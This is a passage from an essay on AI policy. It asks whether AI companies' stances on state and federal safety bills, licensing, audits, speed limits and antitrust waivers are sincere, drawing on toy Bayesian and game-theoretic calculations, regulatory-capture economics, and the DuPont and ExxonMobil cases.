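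The objection about China also holds only if the bill would slow American companies down enough to matter. If ChinaTalk is right that they lead by six or seven months, a law would have to delay them by a good part of that time to change who is ahead, and publishing a safety plan causes almost no delay. Such a law would also do little to help Chinese developers copy American methods, because transparency laws almost always exempt trade secrets, as Williams and Winters (2025) point out in *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*. The China objection is much stronger against a long mandatory pause, which none of the state bills contained.

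A developer that cites China as a reason to oppose regulation should at least want rules that hold China back. OpenAI cited China when it objected to California's bills in 2024 and 2025, but it was slow to support chip export controls. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, it reportedly told lawmakers in November 2026 that it supported them, after months of consideration and some initial reluctance. Such controls benefit any developer whose main worry is China, so reluctance is stronger evidence about sincerity than support is. However, OpenAI may have been reluctant because it doubted that the controls would work. It now argues that an American advantage in chips gives developers more room to pace themselves.

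### "This belongs at a higher level"

Companies that oppose a state bill often say that Congress should handle the issue, and some that oppose a national law call for an international agreement instead. This can be a good reason to oppose a bill. Federal agencies have classified information and technical staff that states lack, and fifty different state tests of the same model would waste time. Mittelsteadt thinks that fifty transparency laws could even make AI models harder to understand.

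A company that says a rule belongs in Congress also implies that it will support the rule there, and we can check whether it did. OpenAI has the longest record. In its August 2024 letter against SB 1047, it named three federal bills it supported. One would give the US AI Safety Institute, a new government testing body, formal congressional backing. The others would widen access to AI research resources and pay for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none of the bills would have required it to do anything.

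The next year it supported the moratorium on state AI laws, which came with no federal rules to replace them. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation, OpenAI (2025) asked California to accept a voluntary safety agreement with a federal agency, rather than a federal law, in place of compliance with state rules.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint did include mandatory federal review. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that the document specified preemption of state laws far more fully than how models would be measured, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess them. On 15 September Lehane said that OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*,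 this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment of developers' work.

For almost 25 months after the letter to Wiener, OpenAI's preference for federal rules mostly served as a reason to have fewer state ones, though Congress seldom had a strong bill close to passing. OpenAI's position in September 2026 was much better, since it was backing an actual federal duty on itself.

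The FRONTIER Act may soon provide a clearer test. The version introduced in July would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version that Trahan outlined on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. A company that wants a strong national rule should support either version, while one that mainly wants relief from the states will lose interest in the new one.

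Trade associations have weaker records. The Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 would "duplicate the federal efforts", but there was no federal law to duplicate then or two years later. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill because it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment". Yet CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising a federal bill that would have prevented much of this fragmentation. CCIA may have had good objections to the federal bill, but fragmentation cannot have been its only concern.

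Anthropic took the opposite approach at first, endorsing SB 53 instead of waiting for Congress. In June 2026 it wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", a line CNA recalled in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden several state laws, so the company, too, has offered to trade state rules for a federal rule that fell short of its own standard.

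### Signs of a real objection

A company that objects to part of a bill can say which part and suggest other wording, as Anthropic did with SB 1047 in July 2024. OpenAI did not criticise a single provision, Wiener complained in Silicon Republic. The White House, which makes the race argument about China, went further in February 2026, when it opposed a Republican bill in Utah that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. White House officials wrote that they were "categorically opposed" and called the bill "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast recounts in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Officials who only wanted a better bill would have had no reason to call it that. The bill died in the state senate.

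Offering amendments is not enough to show that a developer is sincere, because amendments can be meant to kill a bill or make it ineffective. We should ask whether the amended bill would still restrain a careless competitor. Anthropic's changes to SB 1047 did badly by this standard because they removed most of the state's power to act before a disaster.

A company that asks for amendments should support the bill if legislators accept them. In 2024, Anthropic got much of what it asked for on SB 1047 but never endorsed the bill. New York's RAISE Act may be a better example. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised it in June 2025 as too broad, and a year later Amodei listed it among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass. The final version was closer to SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, so the company may have changed its position because the text had improved.

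A sincere opponent should also be able to name an alternative about as strong as the rule it opposes. Research funding, for example, is not a substitute for a safety audit. Anthropic named a strong alternative in October 2026, when it opposed mandatory shutdown switches in California but wanted courts to be able to block a model. That would have been at least as inconvenient for a careless developer.

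The company should take the same position in private, where it has less reason to please the public. This sign is the hardest to observe because private lobbying usually becomes visible only through leaks. The clearest case is Anthropic's draft bill, which was weaker than the company's public requests. After safety advocates reacted angrily, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. That is to its credit, but the original draft is better evidence of its private position than a promise to improve it after a newspaper had published it. No draft bill by Google or Meta has leaked, but that doesn't mean either company asks for more in private than Anthropic does.

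### How much one act reveals

Suppose 200 developers all make the race argument. Half are sincere and would stop racing if their rivals did, while the other half would race anyway. Before we know what a particular developer has done, we should think it 50% likely to be sincere.

Now suppose that 90 of the 100 sincere developers would call for AI regulation in general terms, and that 80 of the insincere ones would too, because it is good publicity. A developer that makes such a call is one of these 170, of whom 90 are sincere. The chance that it is sincere has risen only to 90/170, or 53%, so we have learned almost nothing from the call.

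We learn more from opposition to a specific bill. Suppose 40 of the sincere developers would oppose it for reasons like those above, and 80 of the insincere ones would also oppose it. The chance that an opponent is sincere is then 40/120, or 33%. The table continues the example, and all the numbers are invented.

| What the developer does | Sincere developers that would do it | Insincere developers that would do it | Chance that it is sincere |
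|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for regulation in general terms | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Does not oppose the bill | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Opposes the bill | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Opposes it, offers workable amendments, then supports the amended bill | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Opposes it and does nothing of the kind | 20 | 72 | 22% |

The ratio between the second and third columns determines how much an act reveals about a developer. An act that both kinds of developer perform equally often does not help distinguish them, however impressive it looks. The signs of a real objection are worth looking for because, in the last two rows, developers that opposed the same bill end up at 71% or 22%, depending on what else they did.

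The quality of the bill also matters. If a bill is so badly written that 75 of the 100 sincere developers would oppose it, opposition lowers the chance that a developer is sincere only to 48%. The "bad bill" defence therefore works if the bill really is that bad. The conclusion also depends on how confident the reader was to begin with. Someone who was 80% confident that a developer was sincere before it opposed the ordinary bill should still be 67% confident afterwards, so two reasonable people can read the same letter and disagree about the company that sent it.

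The figure for not opposing the bill is too generous, because a company can stay silent while its trade association opposes it, and many insincere developers would do that.

### Why three objections are not three times the evidence

OpenAI objected to SB 1047 in 2024, to SB 53 in 2025 and to the Massachusetts reviews in 2026. If we counted each objection as separate evidence and applied the figures above, the chance that OpenAI is sincere would fall from 50% to 33%, then to 20%, then to 11%.

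The three objections shouldn't be counted as independent evidence, because they have a common cause. A company that sincerely believes frontier AI is a matter for the federal government will oppose one state bill after another. In the example, the same 40 sincere and 80 insincere developers might oppose all three bills. The probability that an opposing developer is sincere would then be 33% after the third objection, the same as after the first. The right estimate is probably between 11% and 33%, since the bills differed and OpenAI endorsed the one in Illinois.

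Crediting a developer for supporting a bill calls for the same caution. Anthropic has endorsed several safety laws, but it has also built much of its reputation on being the careful company, so a single decision about how to present itself could account for all the endorsements.

We learn more about a developer's sincerity when its usual objection no longer applies. Suppose the 40 sincere developers opposed the state bill only because they wanted a federal one, and 36 of them go on to support a federal bill of similar force, as do 16 of the 80 insincere opponents. A developer that opposed the state bill but supports the federal one is then 69% likely to be sincere (36 out of 52). One that opposes both is 6% likely to be sincere (4 out of 68).

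Support is weaker evidence of sincerity if the federal bill also overrides stricter state laws, because more insincere developers then have a reason to support it. If 40 of them do, support raises the chance that a developer is sincere only to 47% (36 out of 76). OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act in September, when the bill still overrode state laws, so backing the version in Trahan's outline would be considerably stronger evidence.

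### Changed minds, divided companies and votes in Congress

A developer can also sincerely hold a position and later contradict it because it has learned something. In June 2026 Amodei explained his move from transparency to binding rules by writing that "now the risks are clearly here". In September Lehane gave a similar reason for supporting California bills that OpenAI had not previously endorsed.

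Anthropic's requests have mostly become stricter as models have become more capable, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's changes are harder to explain this way. Altman recommended licences in 2023 but called prior approval disastrous in 2025, and his company asked for mandatory rules in 2026. Models improved throughout, so a growing sense of danger could explain the 2026 change but not the 2025 one.

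The political climate fits OpenAI's changes better. Politicians in Washington were worried about AI in 2023 and friendly to the industry in 2025, and voters were about to elect more Democrats in 2026. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described OpenAI's plans for after the midterms as an attempt "to get in sync with the new Washington". These included ideas for mandatory "speed limits" on the most powerful AI systems and a more aggressive effort in Congress. Lehane told them that the company was responding to rapidly advancing capabilities. Both accounts may be true, but a position that follows the political climate could change again with the next election.

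A company may also be divided. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and is spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI says the donation was personal. The New York Times reported in September that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

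We can take OpenAI at its word about the donation and still count it as evidence. Whether OpenAI would accept a binding limit depends on the people who run it, and Brockman is its president. An engineer who signs an open letter has much less say over what the company does, so a disagreement between the engineer and the company is weaker evidence.

Anthropic explains its draft bill partly by political feasibility. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Cimino cited the reluctance of some members of Congress and said the company was still working out whether it could turn newer ideas, such as pacing, into legal language. If votes were the main obstacle, Anthropic should have asked for more once the votes changed, and it did. Within four weeks of the Democratic victories, Amodei was asking for a federal floor that states could exceed. But the leak and the criticism that followed had also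 given Anthropic a reason to ask for more, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the election.

Political feasibility can explain why a company settles for a weak bill, or why it says nothing about a strong one that has no chance of passing. It is a poor explanation for opposing a strong bill, because nobody needs to lobby against a bill that is certain to fail, and a bill that might pass is feasible.

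## Can support for licensing be a way to shut out competitors?

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say the companies want AI rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. If so, support for a binding rule may be no better a sign of sincerity than opposition to one, because a developer that wants to race can back a rule that leaves it with fewer competitors.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. By that definition, a company that profits from a rule has not necessarily captured it, since the rule may also be good for the public.

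### How a company can profit from its own regulation

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* argues that this happens because a producer knows exactly what a licensing requirement is worth to him and can pay a lobbyist to get it, while each consumer loses too little to notice.

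Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new competitors. U.S. airlines succeeded for decades. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the board that regulated them approved no new trunk carriers (major airlines) in 40 years.

Regulatory capture sometimes involves corrupt officials, but it doesn't require them. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States. Its officials accepted meals, gifts and occasionally illegal payments from the companies they were supposed to inspect. The Obama administration abolished the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

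In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), added an explanation of why such rules are popular. In the American South, Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted people to be sober, and bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed so that they could sell more illegal liquor. According to The Advocates' *Regulation Without Romance*, the Baptists in this theory make the public moral case, while the bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with some of the money they expect to make.

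Yandle has applied the idea to AI in an article listed on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that many AI safety advocates are sincere, but warns that a coalition between them and profit-seeking companies can still lead to regulatory capture. Both groups can exist within one company, whose researchers may sincerely fear a catastrophe while its finance staff notice that audits would burden start-ups.

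In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals must then charge more or sell less, and the company can take their customers or raise its own prices. It doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war, and the rivals don't have to go bankrupt.

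In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company claimed that large ones had used this method. It said they had agreed with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry, knowing this would hurt small mines more because large mines used more machines and fewer workers.

### The same bill for a large developer and a small one

Suppose an AI law costs every developer $20 million a year in auditors, lawyers and reports, whatever its size. The figures are invented.

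| Developer | Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $40 billion | $20 million | 0.05% |
| Medium | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Small | $50 million | $20 million | 40% |

The small developer probably closes or gives up building its own models. The large one gains only if it picks up enough of the customers. Suppose the law drives out ten small developers with revenue of $50 million each, a fifth of that spending moves to the large developer, and it keeps half of the new revenue as profit. It earns an extra $50 million and pays $20 million to comply, so it is $30 million better off. If the law drives out only three, it earns an extra $15 million and ends up $5 million worse off.

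Even the $30 million is less than a thousandth of the large developer's revenue, so the developer would hardly campaign for a law just to gain the customers of ten tiny competitors. Its motive is much stronger if one of the ten would otherwise have become a serious rival, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore most plausible where newcomers have a real chance of reaching the frontier.

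### Who makes the charge against AI developers

As soon as Altman proposed licences in 2023, economists and commentators argued that they could shut out competitors. Econlib's *Beware Calls for AI Regulation* argued that the cost of building models already made it difficult to enter the market and that regulatory capture would make it "virtually impossible". In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture that relied on frightening people (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026).

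Sacks had left that post by September 2026, when Amodei published his essay on pacing. Townhall's column quotes Sacks as replying, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He said that if the companies insisted on a regulatory framework of their own, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an exemption from competition law at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that these companies wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson named no company and said this was his personal opinion,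 but Koenig (2026), in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, took the remarks as casting doubt on the companies' sincerity.

A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). His two statements are consistent because, if entry gets cheaper, established developers have more to gain from keeping newcomers out, and the same $20 million becomes a larger share of the cost of entry.

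On 30 September, Senator Hawley said, "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations", as MeriTalk reported. Hawley does want regulation. He has a bill with Blumenthal and was about to propose another that would make companies liable for recklessly designed agents. He objects to the companies' role in drafting the rules. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) makes the same complaint, arguing that the industry accepts regulation as long as the industry has designed it. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the rules and so controlled them from the beginning.

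Supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run, have the most to fear. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, claimed in November 2025 that people seeking regulatory capture were spreading fear so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. The commentator James Pethokoukis, in a passage reposted in Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, called the informal national-security review of new models "dicey" for a wealthy frontier company and "impossible" for an open-model start-up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to the business of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI.

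Some of these arguments would count against sincere companies too. A developer that races only because its rivals do would ask for a slowdown that binds everyone. Townhall's *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* (2026) treats this as suspicious in Amodei's case, remarking that the slowdown he wants is "conveniently" meant for everyone and adding "Of course it is." A company that asked for a rule binding only itself would give critics no grounds for the capture charge, but it would be asking for unilateral restraint. Sacks's test has a similar problem because sincere and insincere companies would both propose a regulatory framework, so we need to look at what the framework contains.

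### Replies to the charge

The simplest reply is that most of the proposed laws exempt small companies. In the example, a revenue threshold of $500 million would reduce the small developer's cost from $20 million to nothing. California's SB 53 has such a threshold for its heavier duties, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers only companies with large revenues or research budgets. Townhall's first column warns that in an approval process based on model size "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". But start-ups below such a threshold normally wouldn't need approval.

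A threshold gives less protection to a medium-sized developer, which pays 4% of its revenue as soon as it reaches $500 million, while its largest competitor pays 0.05%. It might prefer to keep its revenue just below the threshold. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that the White House Accord would also favor large developers if Congress turned it into law, because the signatories already have the safety teams and board committees it describes, while mid-sized and open-model developers would have to build them. Legislators could charge developers in proportion to their revenue and pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic proposed such a fund in its letter to Newsom, but without charges proportional to revenue.

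Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, rejects the comparison with classic regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he says that real capture happens over years and mostly out of sight, while the AI debate is public and the public is wary of the industry. Stigler's mechanism depends on consumers not noticing, and businesses lose much of their power over an issue once voters are watching it. The history of the Minerals Management Service fits this, since few people knew the agency existed before the oil spill.

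Public attention is only partial protection. Research by Orkun Saka, Yuemei Ji and Clement Minaudier, described in ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture*, found that after financial crises, political leaders facing term limits were much more likely to introduce reforms that favoured banks over the public, even though few issues get more attention than a banking crisis. Attention also fades when the work becomes technical. Amodei's November proposal leaves an agency to set the thresholds for blocking a model, and the agency might do so years after the public has lost interest, advised mostly by people who work for the developers.

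The critics have interests as well. Aidan Gomez, one of the proposal's harshest critics, co-founded Cohere, which competes with Anthropic. LeCun worked for Meta when he made his accusation, and Townhall's first column names Meta as the competitor that the rules would hurt most. Sacks is a technology investor who served a president opposed to AI regulation. None of this makes them wrong, but a reader who discounts Amodei's arguments because he stands to gain should discount theirs too.

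The largest AI companies have also spent much more effort on avoiding regulation than on obtaining it. The Washington Examiner's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* recalls policy discussions at which people warned about overregulation, and says those lobbying for lighter rules were always "the largest firms". If heavy rules were a good way to shut out competitors, Meta should not have spent millions on politics to prevent them. OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025 is also hard to explain as capture, since an established leader that wanted to keep newcomers out should have kept asking for licences. The Los Angeles Times column quotes Altman advocating a "lighter touch regulatory stance" in the autumn of 2026. These companies probably usually care more about the cost of obeying rules than about the chance to burden others.

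### When does support cost something?

Talking is easy, so it doesn't persuade people who already doubt the speaker. In economics, a costly signal is an act that shows someone has a certain quality because it would be too burdensome for anyone without it. Michael Spence's 1973 example was a degree. If capable people find studying easier than others do, an employer can learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

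An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if it would burden an insincere company more than a sincere one. Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that backs candidates who support AI safety shows that it wanted those candidates to win, but a company hoping to shut out competitors might have given as much.

The earlier payoffs show what kind of support works as a signal. A rule that holds both developers back is worth 2 points to a forced racer and −2 to a willing one. Suppose that publicly supporting it also earns either of them 0.5 points of goodwill, and raises the chance of the rule becoming law by *p*. Support is then worth

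0.5 + 2*p* to the forced racer and 0.5 − 2*p* to the willing one.

The willing racer does best to support the rule as long as *p* is below 0.25, because it gains goodwill with little risk that the rule becomes law. Above 0.25, it will stay silent or oppose the rule, and only the forced racer will keep supporting it.

Now suppose that the rule would also keep out newcomers, which is worth *c* to each of them. The willing racer's support is worth

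0.5 + *p*(*c* − 2).

If *c* is 1, it supports the rule until *p* reaches 0.5. If *c* is 2 or more, it supports the rule however likely the law becomes, so we can learn nothing from its support. Support is therefore weak evidence of sincerity whenever a rule's value to supporters as a barrier is close to what the rule takes from them, but the capture charge doesn't show that they are insincere.

We should therefore give more credit for supporting a rule that would hurt the supporter now, since harm in the distant future is easier to accept and perhaps to escape. The rule should also bind the leading developers hardest, which reduces *c*. Somebody the supporter does not control should enforce it, because a developer that can soften the rule later is not risking the full 2 points.

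### Licences, audits, speed limits and a waiver

The table applies these criteria to four measures that developers have requested.

| Measure | Does it hurt the supporter now? | Does it bind the leaders hardest? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Only if it covers the supporter's current models | Not if newcomers wait for licences while existing models stay on sale | A public agency |
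| Outside audits | A little | No, since much of the cost is fixed | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditors |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Yes, from its next much stronger model | Probably | A public agency, though breaches would be hard to see |
| Antitrust waiver | No, it removes a restriction | No | The companies, unless the government supervises them |

Support for licensing can be strong or weak evidence of sincerity, depending on whether the licence covers the supporter's existing products. OpenAI's 2023 scheme exempted everything it was selling, so it gave up nothing. Supporting a licence that it needed for its existing models would have been stronger evidence, because an agency could have taken its business away. In practice, approval requirements can hit the leading companies first. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory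 Debt*, point out that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, and a limit that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to put on its next release, both ended within weeks after informal negotiations. A small company might not have had the contacts to negotiate, which supports Pethokoukis's complaint.

The charge that companies support rules to shut out competitors fits outside audits best. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. If a law made every developer buy evaluation on that scale, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 40% of its revenue on it. A small developer would presumably need much less, but nobody has shown that the cost falls in proportion to size.

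The magazine also alleges that METR, a non-profit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has ties to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works at the company. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The allegation is a good reason to let a public body choose the evaluators, but not to do without them, since developers would then be judging themselves.

Developers and outsiders also disagree about who should enforce the rules. In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage self-regulator that Thomas also wants to copy, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. FINRA is much better than a voluntary club because the government supervises it, but its members have more influence over it than they would over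 an independent agency. The three competitors who praised the idea would help to run such a body, so their praise is weak evidence that they would accept an independent regulator.

**A speed limit on self-improvement** is the hardest of the four to explain as an attempt to shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days after training a "much more capable" model would slow developers most if their models already do much of their research. A start-up with weaker models would lose little by waiting and would gain two or three months to catch up. But if "much more capable" meant better than the developer's own last model, rather than better than anyone's, a start-up might have to wait just as long while trying to close the gap.

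Developers still have a selfish reason to want such a limit. Racing is expensive, and OpenAI was on course to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Townhall's first column. If every developer slowed down, each could spend less on training without losing customers to the others. A company that wanted the limit for this reason could truthfully say that it raced only because its rivals did. It would be misleading us only if it said that it wanted to slow down for safety.

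Support for an antitrust waiver is the weakest signal of sincerity. American competition law, mainly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices. An agreement to slow the release of better models could look very similar to one of these. According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

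A developer gives up nothing by asking for permission to cooperate with its competitors, and it would be bound only by an agreement that the companies could change themselves. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, objects in *Slippery slop* that this amounts to letting the companies police themselves, and recalls that Meta's own oversight measures after 2018 seemed designed to hold off government scrutiny. She wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. Those companies would be giving up a lot if they supported their own breakup.

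OpenAI doubts that an antitrust waiver is needed. Business Today reports that Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without one, and that the three were already discussing an industry standards body. Several antitrust experts agreed with him, noting that authorities have long allowed companies to share information about cybersecurity. They are probably right about exchanging safety methods, but the argument is less convincing for an agreement to limit the pace of development, which is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

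Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver is therefore understandable, and he asked for regulation of all American frontier companies in the same essay. But a law that set the limits would make most of the waiver unnecessary, since companies that obey the same statute aren't conspiring. Competitors may also lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust law. A developer that wants joint restraint more than private talks should put most of its effort into getting the law passed.

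### DuPont and ExxonMobil

Other industries have faced the same suspicion, and in two cases we know what happened later. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent years opposing regulation and questioning the evidence.

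In September 1986 DuPont began supporting international limits on CFCs. The United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and most European countries had not followed. American producers feared that another national law would shift business to their European competitors. DuPont was therefore making a race argument, and it supported rules that would also bind its competitors, as the sincerity test requires. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

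DuPont also had a commercial motive. It was working on substitutes that would cost much more than CFCs, and few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw a chance to profit from a ban. CFCs were only about 2% of its sales, so it risked little. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not yet justify the drastic cuts they wanted. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely, which the treaty did not yet require.

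By the criteria above, DuPont's support for CFC limits in 1986 was moderately good evidence of sincerity. Governments would enforce the limits, which would fall heavily on DuPont as the biggest producer, but selling substitutes would make the loss much easier to bear. Its motives were clearly mixed, and the treaty protected the ozone layer anyway. AI developers have no obvious substitute to sell if a law slows down their main product, so they would give up more by making a similar request.

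ExxonMobil had said since 2009 that it favoured a tax on carbon emissions. In 2021 reporters from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as recruiters and secretly filmed Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington. McCoy said that nobody was going to propose such a tax, and that supporting it "gives us a talking point". The chief executive, Darren Woods, replied that the remarks did not represent the company's position and that it still supported a price on carbon.

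McCoy may have exaggerated to impress a supposed recruiter, but his job was to tell legislators what ExxonMobil wanted, so he was better placed than most to know how hard it was pushing for the carbon tax. In the formula, he was describing a *p* close to zero, where support brings goodwill with almost no risk of a law. ExxonMobil also joined a group whose original 2017 plan would have paired the tax with an end to many climate regulations and lawsuits. Oil companies could have gained from that plan even if they disliked the tax, much as an AI company can gain from a federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

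Members of Congress had introduced several carbon tax bills by 2021, and ExxonMobil could have responded to McCoy's remarks by campaigning for one of them. AI developers that praised regulation while Washington was passing none took about as little risk as ExxonMobil did. The Democratic victories in November 2026 raised *p*, so praise for a bill in 2027 could help make it law, and a developer that does not want that law has more reason to keep quiet.

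## Is it reasonable to reject a rule that cannot be verified?

A developer or government can want everyone to slow down and still reject a rule that its rivals could secretly break, because it could end up being the only one to slow down. With the payoffs in the first table (3 for joint restraint, 1 for a race that both join and −2 for restraint alone), a forced racer needs to think its rival is more than 60% likely to comply before it accepts the rule. One that puts the chance at 50% can sincerely reject it.

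OpenAI made an early version of this objection in its 2023 post on superintelligence. Altman and his co-founders wrote that stopping its creation would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. They pointed out that building it gets cheaper every year and that the number of people trying is growing fast.

Those are good reasons to doubt a permanent, worldwide stop, but limiting the pace of the largest projects would mean watching far fewer people. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" and expressed some hope that an international inspection agency could work. So the remark about surveillance does not rule out every AI treaty, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

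Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government, applies the objection to a deal with China. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says he expects a deadly AI accident to push the two leaders into negotiating a slowdown, but that Washington lacks the technology to confirm confidently that China has stopped. The dialogue that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 does not help, because it has no verification or enforcement mechanisms, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out.

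### How good do inspections have to be?

The 60% threshold assumes that nobody ever catches a cheat. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a cheating rival with probability *d*, and that the honest party may then start racing again. It gets 1 in that case instead of −2. If *q* is the probability that the rival complies, accepting the rule is worth

3*q* + (1 − *q*)[*d* − 2(1 − *d*)] = 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(3*d* − 2).

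This beats the 1 point from an open race if

*q* > 3(1 − *d*) / (5 − 3*d*).

When *d* is 0, the threshold is 60%, as before. It falls to about 43% if inspectors catch half of all cheats and to 13% if they catch nine in ten. With nine in ten caught, a forced racer should sign even if it thinks its rival is 80% likely to cheat, because it will probably find out and return to the race it would have been in anyway.

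Inspections also change what the rival does. If the rival cheats while the other side complies, it gets 5 if nobody notices and 1 if inspectors catch it, so cheating is worth 5 − 4*d*, while complying is worth 3. Once *d* is above one half, a rival that is itself a forced racer does better to comply, even if the only punishment is the end of the deal. A rival that wants to race will cheat however good the inspectors are, because getting caught only gives it the open race it preferred, so deterring it takes a penalty beyond the end of the deal.

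The model leaves out the lead that a cheater gains before it is caught. A rival that has trained in secret for six months keeps what it has built. Suppose the honest party is therefore behind when inspectors catch the cheat, and gets 0 instead of 1. Even if inspectors catch every cheat, it then needs to think there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will comply. The table shows the chance of compliance that the honest party would need in this case, and the chance needed by a government that thinks undetected cheating would be a disaster worth −20.

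| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Original payoffs | Ground lost before detection | Undetected cheating is a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 91% |
| 50% | 43% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 13% | 38% | 51% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

If a rival cheats, how much ground a country loses depends on how quickly it finds out and how far ahead it was. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could keep some of its lead even if it slowed down alone, partly because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power and China is short of chips. If so, the United States could find out late that China had cheated and still be ahead. China has no such lead, so it has more reason than the United States to insist on fast detection.

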